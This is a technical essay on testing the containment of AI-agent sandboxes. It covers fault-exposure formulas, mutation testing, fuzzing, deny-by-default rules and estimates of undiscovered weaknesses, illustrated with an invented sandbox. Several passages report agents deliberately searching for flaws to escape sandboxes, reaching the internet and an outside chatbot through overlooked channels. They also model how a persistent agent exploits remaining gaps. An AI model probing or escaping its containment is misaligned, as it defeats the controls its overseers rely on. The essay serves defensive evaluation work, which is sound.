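Detectable faults appear at a rate of λC and last for T/2 on average, because the average fault appears halfway between two tests. This gives the first term. Undetectable faults appear at a rate of λ(1 − C) and last until the end of the service life, L/2 on average. Control Global's *SIS* describes this as two clocks. Each proof test resets the clock for the faults it can find, while the clock for the others runs until somebody replaces or rebuilds the device.

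Suppose a sandbox develops 0.02 faults a week, or about one a year. The tests detect 90% of faults and run weekly, and the service life is 52 weeks. The exposure is then

0.02 × 0.9 × 1 / 2 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 52 / 2 = 0.009 + 0.052 = 0.061

So the sandbox has an undetected fault about 6% of the time, or roughly three weeks a year. About 85% of that time comes from the one fault in ten that the tests can't detect.

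| Case | From detectable faults | From undetectable faults | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Test twice a week (T = 0.5) | 0.0045 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Test every day (T = 1/7) | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Detect 99% of faults (C = 0.99) | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Rebuild every four weeks (L = 4) | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Halving the time between tests barely changes total exposure, while raising C to 0.99 cuts it by three-quarters. OpenAI tests its containment continually, which brings T close to zero, but the remaining exposure depends on C. OpenAI could estimate C by planting weaknesses and counting how many its models find.

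Frequent rebuilding may be less effective than it looks, because it is easy to underestimate L for a sandbox. Many teams launch a new sandbox for each run, which suggests an L of a few hours. But a fault in the template, the launch script or the supplier's network comes back with every new copy, so L for that fault is the time until somebody overhauls whatever contains it.

The formula also shows what it costs to test the wrong environment. If a fault exists only in the deployed sandbox, tests that run only on the template have no chance of detecting it, whatever their mutation score. If half of all faults are like this, C falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the formula gives an exposure of 0.29. (The approximation overstates values this large, and the exact figure is about 0.24.)

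### What the formula assumes

The formula treats λ as constant, but sandbox faults probably come in bursts because configurations tend to break when somebody changes them, which is a good reason to test after every change. A test run immediately after a faulty update can find the fault within minutes, while weekly testing takes half a week on average to find it.

Rausand and Lundteigen ignore repair time. This is reasonable if a failed test stops all agents until the team fixes the fault. If agents keep working during the two-day repair, the exposure in the example rises by about 0.005.

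The formula also assumes that tests always detect certain faults and never detect others, which suits scripted probes better than agent runs. It assumes that testing causes no new faults, so it doesn't allow for somebody forgetting to switch a safeguard back on after a test. It also describes only a single safeguard. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives the same formula for one component, but a different formula for two components that back each other up, which includes a beta factor for failures with a shared cause.

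The most uncertain value is usually C. A mutation score is only a rough substitute for it, partly because it gives every listed weakening the same weight. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that a manufacturer's figure for coverage may need checking against the actual test conditions. A sandbox vendor's figure may need the same check.

Finally, the probability that an agent gets out depends on what the agent tries as well as on exposure. In a plant where emergencies happen at random times, exposure is similar to the probability of failure, because the chance that the valve is broken when needed equals the share of time it spends broken. But an agent may find a fault soon after it appears if it keeps trying different actions, or may never find it if it never tries anything forbidden.

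### The invented suite: a host with 37 refusal points

The agents in the invented example work on three hosts, but the team has run its scripted tests only on one of them and on the copies in the virtual machine. It now takes the 56 scripted tests that work with every safeguard on and runs them on all three hosts while no agents are present. All 56 pass on two of the hosts, but two fail on the third.

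When the team reads back the rules in effect on that host, it finds 37 refusal points instead of 40. The launch script has loaded an old network file that lacks three rules. Two of the missing rules, including the one for IPv6, account for the failed tests. The third has a backup, so its probe still passes, and the team can detect its absence only from the count.

The team corrects the launch script and adopts the four checks. The six probes it picks for the start of each run take 20 seconds with their controls. They would kill only 6 of the 38 mutants in the score, but they would reveal open internet access immediately. The team will also run the 56 tests every week and after every change, and the eight tests of individual layers every four weeks.

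To estimate its exposure, the team assumes 0.02 faults a week and guesses that none of its tests can detect a tenth of them. It divides the rest in proportion to the mutation results, 30 to 8. The weekly tests then detect 71% of all faults, and the tests of individual layers detect another 19%:

0.02 × (0.71 × 1 + 0.19 × 4 + 0.10 × 52) / 2 ≈ 0.067

This counts any broken refusal, even if a backup still blocks the action. Without the tests of individual layers, that 19% would also go unnoticed until the end of the year, and the exposure would be 0.158. Running those tests weekly instead of every four weeks would reduce the exposure only from 0.067 to 0.061, because 0.052 of that comes from the faults that none of the tests can detect.

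## Looking for faults that no deliberate weakening represents

The invented suite kills all 38 mutants in its score, but each of those mutants deletes a refusal that somebody had already written. Real sandboxes also fail in ways nobody had listed. A high mutation score is evidence about those failures only to the extent that mutants resemble real faults. Researchers have measured this resemblance for ordinary programs, but apparently not yet for sandboxes.

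### Why small changes might stand for real faults

No finite set of test inputs can show that an arbitrary program is correct, because some wrong program will always give the right answers on those inputs and fail on another. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues therefore assume that the programmer was competent and understood the task, so that a wrong program is "close" to a correct one. The tests then only have to distinguish the program from similar programs, and mutants are a sample of these.

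The other assumption is the coupling effect, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed this in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), and Offutt's experiments supported it for combinations of artificial changes. For mutation testing to work, the effect must also hold between artificial changes and the mistakes people really make.

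The competence assumption is plausible for rule files, where administrators do make small slips, but it fits whole sandboxes less well. In the environments that Irregular built, the isolation controls were not configured for the tests at all. A mutant with a whole safeguard switched off represents that large mistake well enough. A sandbox whose designers misunderstood what an agent could do is harder to represent, because every rule may be exactly as they intended.

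### How often real faults resemble mutants

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one had an extra test that exposed the fault. They ran both suites on mutants of the corrected program and counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the extra test killed additional mutants.

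By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants, but often to only a few. When the extra test reached no new code, it killed two additional mutants on average, and in 40% of cases it killed none. A team that carelessly excludes a few surviving mutants could discard the only ones that would have led it to a real fault.

Just and colleagues also compared automatically generated suites that detected a fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score in roughly 66% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the program, where chance would give 50%. In four of the five programs, mutation scores predicted fault detection better than statement coverage did.

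The researchers examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Better mutation tools could have imitated 32 of them. For the other 63, or 17% of all the faults (rounded down), they saw no suitable kind of mutant:

| Kind of fault in the Java programs | Number | A possible counterpart in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | The rules are correct, but the filter applies them to the wrong part of a request |
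| Extra code that should not be there | 7 | An exception made for one task is still in force |
| Call to a similar but wrong method | 5 | A check reads the permissions of the wrong file |
| Check missing in one place | 4 | One tool skips a permission check that the others use |
| Numerical error | 4 | A check breaks down on very large numbers |
| Broken assumption of a library | 3 | A safeguard relies on a property that the operating system does not promise |
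| Fault that only one particular value exposes | 3 | A blocked range admits a single address |

Sandbox teams can imitate some of these faults more easily than Java programmers can. For example, they can create an unwanted exception to a rule by adding an entry to an allow-list. A missing check is harder to imitate. If nine tools call a shared permission check and a tenth doesn't, tests of the nine can kill every mutant of the check while the tenth remains unprotected.

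Later studies broadly agree that many real faults are coupled to mutants, though the proportion depends on how coupling is defined. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a 2022 repetition with a larger collection of Java faults again found high coupling. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults on a graded scale. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault.

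In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues challenged the use of mutation scores to predict how well a test suite detects real faults. In large C and Java programs, they found that the scores correlated only weakly with real fault detection once they held suite size fixed. Yet the suites with the highest scores still detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Chen and colleagues' objection to fixing suite size applies here as it did to coverage. Even without that objection, the results support using surviving mutants to choose which test to write next, but not reading a score of 90% as a 90% chance of catching the next real fault.

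Security faults are closer to what a containment suite must find. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 vulnerabilities in Java software with mutants that a language model made by filling in blanked-out pieces of code. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, at least one mutant failed a test that the vulnerability also failed, and for 25 of the 45 (56%), at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests. Many of these vulnerabilities fail only one test, which makes an exact match easier. Only 3.9% of the mutants matched a vulnerability exactly, so a small random sample might contain none of them.

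Just et al. and Garg et al. both mutated programs that developers had already corrected. In one example from Garg et al., the developers had fixed a vulnerability by adding a check, and the matching mutant disabled that check, which the faulty program did not have. The studies therefore show that a test able to expose a fault often kills a mutant of the repaired program, but not that mutating the faulty program would have led anyone to write the test. This limitation matters most for missing refusals. The studies also include only faults that somebody had found and could reproduce with a test, whereas a sandbox team worries most about faults nobody has found.

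### An agent that looks for the one gap

People who use ordinary software run into its faults more or less by chance, so the share of faults that a suite detects is a useful figure. But a capable agent that wants to leave its sandbox can search for faults deliberately. If 19 of 20 weaknesses are gone, it can keep trying until it finds the last one. Mutants may not represent that weakness, because they imitate administrators' mistakes and it may not resemble one.

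Events at OpenAI in 2026 support this objection. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports that agents in the company's training and evaluation systems began looking for a way onto the open internet around April. By late May, they had found previously unknown flaws in the only software they were allowed to use to reach the network. Deleting or loosening a rule does not represent such a flaw, because the software that enforces the rules can be faulty even when every rule is correct.

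However, many of the openings that agents have used were ordinary mistakes, such as Irregular's open internet access and the misconfigured sandboxes that Anthropic found in its internal evaluations. Even at OpenAI, according to Green, staff rebuilt the affected machine without repairing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. A suite that misses a deleted rule also seems unlikely to detect anything subtler.

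How much protection a team gains by removing ordinary weaknesses depends on how persistently the agent searches. Suppose k weaknesses remain, and the agent finds and uses each one with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Chance of using each weakness | Breach with 20 weaknesses | Breach with 4 weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.02 | 33% | 8% |
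| s = 0.30 | 99.9% | 76% |

Removing 16 of the 20 weaknesses cuts the risk by about three-quarters if the agent rarely exploits a weakness, but by only a quarter if it searches hard for one. The objection is therefore right that a mutation score doesn't measure the chance of containing a determined agent. But it doesn't apply to the listed weakenings, because if one appears and a test fails, the team can repair it before running any agent, however capable.

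### Imitating evasion as well as mistakes

A tester can also model mutants on what someone trying to evade a check might do. Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021) did this in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* with MASC, a system that tests programs that scan source code for insecure uses of cryptography. MASC inserts insecure code into real applications and records whether a scanner reports it. Because MASC changes the scanned code and not the scanner, the equivalent for a sandbox is to vary the forbidden action and leave the safeguards unchanged.

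The researchers considered developers who misuse cryptography by accident, those who create a new problem while trying in good faith to fix one, and those who hide a problem from the scanner to finish a job quickly. They justified including the last group by citing the security engineer Ross Anderson's advice that any protection that really matters needs "hostile review".

MASC produced 20,303 mutants from a catalogue of 105 known kinds of misuse. The nine scanners missed an average of 7,540 each. Ami and colleagues examined 350 of the missed mutants and traced them to 19 flaws, or 76 cases when each flaw is counted once for every scanner that had it. The plainest version of each misuse would have exposed 31 of these cases. The other 45 were found only because MASC had varied the code. For example, one scanner detected the name of an obsolete cipher in capitals but not in lower case, although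 the programming language accepts both.

A containment suite with only one plain probe per refusal point could have similar gaps. Generated variants of a forbidden action, such as other spellings of a path or address, are easy to add, and the positive controls still apply to each variant.

MASC also missed that two of the scanners read only part of many applications. One of them couldn't handle programs split across several files, and it detected just 871 of 2,515 mutants until the researchers repaired it. It also skipped any code with "android" in certain positions in its package name, which excluded LinkedIn's app among others. Ami and colleagues found these gaps before they analysed the missed mutants, and they state that MASC's own evaluation did not detect them.

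When a scanner misses a mutant, the result looks the same whether it misjudged the code or never opened the file. Sandbox probes have the same problem if safeguards log only their refusals. When a forbidden action succeeds, the team can't tell whether a safeguard approved it or never checked it. Logging approvals as well lets the team distinguish the two.

### Refusals that nobody wrote

Deleting refusals can't reveal one that nobody wrote. Hill learned this when the evidence verifier wrongly accepted a submission after its perfect score. The surviving deletions pointed to three of the four forgeries that Hill had found by hand, but not to the fourth, which depended on a missing refusal.

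The usual remedy is to deny by default, which means refusing every action that no rule explicitly permits. A forgotten rule then blocks something useful and somebody complains, whereas if the default were to allow, it would leave a hole that nobody notices.

Teams can't take this default for granted. Hill points to in-toto, a framework for checking how software was built, in which every list of rules ends with an unwritten rule that allows everything else. The specification warns about this and recommends that users end each list with an explicit refusal. Hill's verifier had a similar weakness, which refusing unknown severity labels would have prevented. It gave them a weight of zero instead, so capitalising a label removed a failed case from a security score.

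A team that switches to denying by default also has to change its mutants. Deleting one refusal may no longer have an effect, because the default refuses the same action, as happened with two of the invented sandbox's tool rules. Mutants that add an entry to an allow-list or reverse the default are then more useful.

Somebody still has to decide what to permit. In *Mining Sandboxes* (2016), Konrad Jamrozik and colleagues proposed deriving the list of permitted resources from tests. Their prototype runs an Android app on automatically generated inputs, records which resources the app uses, and then blocks all others. Deriving a sandbox took less than an hour per app.

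Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, applied the idea to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They ran test suites on eight Docker containers and permitted only the calls they had observed. The resulting sandboxes allowed 66 to 105 calls, compared with more than 300 under Docker's standard settings. In trials of the containers' main functions, the new limits blocked nothing legitimate.

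Tests can't prove that a program will never make some unusual call, but with this approach a sandbox can refuse every call that the tests did not produce, including calls that nobody thought to list.

The method is fairly coarse, however. A container that only prints a message needed 24 system calls, 22 of which came from Docker's own start-up. Wan and colleagues also allowed each listed call to take any arguments, so if a container may open one file, the list doesn't stop it from opening others. A separate safeguard has to prevent that.

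Agents are a harder case than web servers and databases because an agent's work changes from task to task. A list recorded on only a few tasks will block legitimate work, but adding many more may make it very permissive. If the agent does something forbidden during the recording, the list will permit it. It is safer to record scripted tasks without a model and have a person compare the list with the policy.

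Where both the configuration and the policy are in a precise language, software can make part of that comparison. It looks for a request r that satisfies

configuration allows r, and policy forbids r

If the software proves that no such r exists, the configuration permits nothing that the policy forbids. Margrave, the tool that Martin and Xie used to find equivalent mutants, compares access-control policies in much the same way. Probes can't provide this proof because 2³² possible addresses and 2¹⁶ ports make about 280 trillion combinations, which would take almost 9,000 years to try at a thousand probes a second.

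The proof applies to a mathematical model of the configuration. It doesn't show that the filter behaves as the model does, that the host has loaded this configuration, or that the policy covers everything it should. The first two still need live probes, and a person has to review the policy for omissions.

### Channels and flaws that nobody knows about

An agent may reach the outside through a channel that is missing from the inventory. The 15 action paths Toyoda and colleagues listed are a good starting point. To find more, a team can list every program, device and service visible from inside the sandbox and check what each one can reach. The team can then remove whatever the agent doesn't need, which is more reliable than writing a rule to refuse it.

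Some channels are hard to recognise because they exist for another purpose. Green reports that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model in September after an agent used a basic network service to reach an outside chatbot. An inventory organised by purpose may list such a service as harmless infrastructure.

Flaws in the isolation software are harder still to look for, since changes to its configuration don't represent them. Fuzz testing is one way to look for them. It sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether something happens that never should. The tester doesn't have to specify the right answer for each input, only a general rule, such as that nothing may reach the listener outside. Generated cases exposed the defect in how the system Shaw tested handled very large numbers.

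Dijkstra's warning that testing can't show the absence of bugs applies to fuzz testing too. According to *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020), it applies even when the tester uses the source code to choose the inputs.

Programs that search source code for flaws also miss many of them. Hill cites an evaluation by Lipp and colleagues in which leading C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real programs. A mathematical proof can rule out flaws that such programs miss, and the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a machine-checked proof of its code in 2009. Most agents run on far larger software that has no such proof. The agents' owners can install patches promptly and put a different kind of isolation around the sandbox, so that one unknown flaw doesn't let an agent through both.

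Independent experts can look for all of these faults at once, because they don't have to work from the team's list. They should receive the design, the configuration and the source code, since having to work these out would only take time away from searching. The team should ask them to record failed attempts as well as the weaknesses they find. For each weakness, the team can then repair the sandbox, write a test with a positive control, and, where possible, add a mutant that reintroduces the weakness.

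### The invented suite: two teams and 16 weaknesses

The owners of the invented sandbox hire two expert teams and keep them apart. One team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10. Six weaknesses appear in both reports, so the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 in all.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. Here, the first team's 12 weaknesses are the marked fish. The second team found 6 of them, or half. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, its 10 must be half of the total:

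N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

With 16 weaknesses found, about 4 remain unseen. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. It would have been 7 if the overlap had been 5, and 2 if the overlap had been 7.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that each team is equally likely to find any weakness. Teams with similar training and tools tend to find the same obvious weaknesses and miss the same obscure ones. This raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the sandbox really has 30 weaknesses:

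| | Weaknesses | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Obscure | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 10 | 6.2 |

These are the average results if the teams work independently within each row. They are almost identical to the real reports, but about 14 weaknesses remain unseen instead of 4. Weaknesses that neither team's methods can reveal don't affect the figures, so there could be any number of them.

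Teams that rely on the same AI model are especially likely to share blind spots, as the coding agents did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. It is better to choose teams with different methods and let each search the whole sandbox. If one team examines only the network and the other only the files, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. The owners must also check carefully whether two reports describe the same weakness, because each missed match raises the estimate.

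They sort the 16 weaknesses by kind:

| Kind of weakness | Found |
|---|---|
| An existing rule is too loose | 4 |
| No rule refuses the action | 7 |
| The inventory lacks the channel | 3 |
| The isolation software has a flaw | 2 |

The 40 mutants, which all delete an existing refusal, represent none of these. Mutants that widen a range might have led the owners to better tests of the four loose rules. No change to the existing rules would have represented the other twelve.

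The owners tighten the four rules, install repaired isolation software, and add ten refusals for the missing rules and channels, which brings the sandbox to 50 refusal points. The existing tests kill 38 of the 48 deletion mutants that count towards the score, so the score falls from 100% to 79%. The owners then write a test for each of the 16 weaknesses, for a total of 90 tests. Ten of the new tests kill the ten new mutants and bring the score back to 100%, but the estimate of at least four undiscovered weaknesses stays the same.
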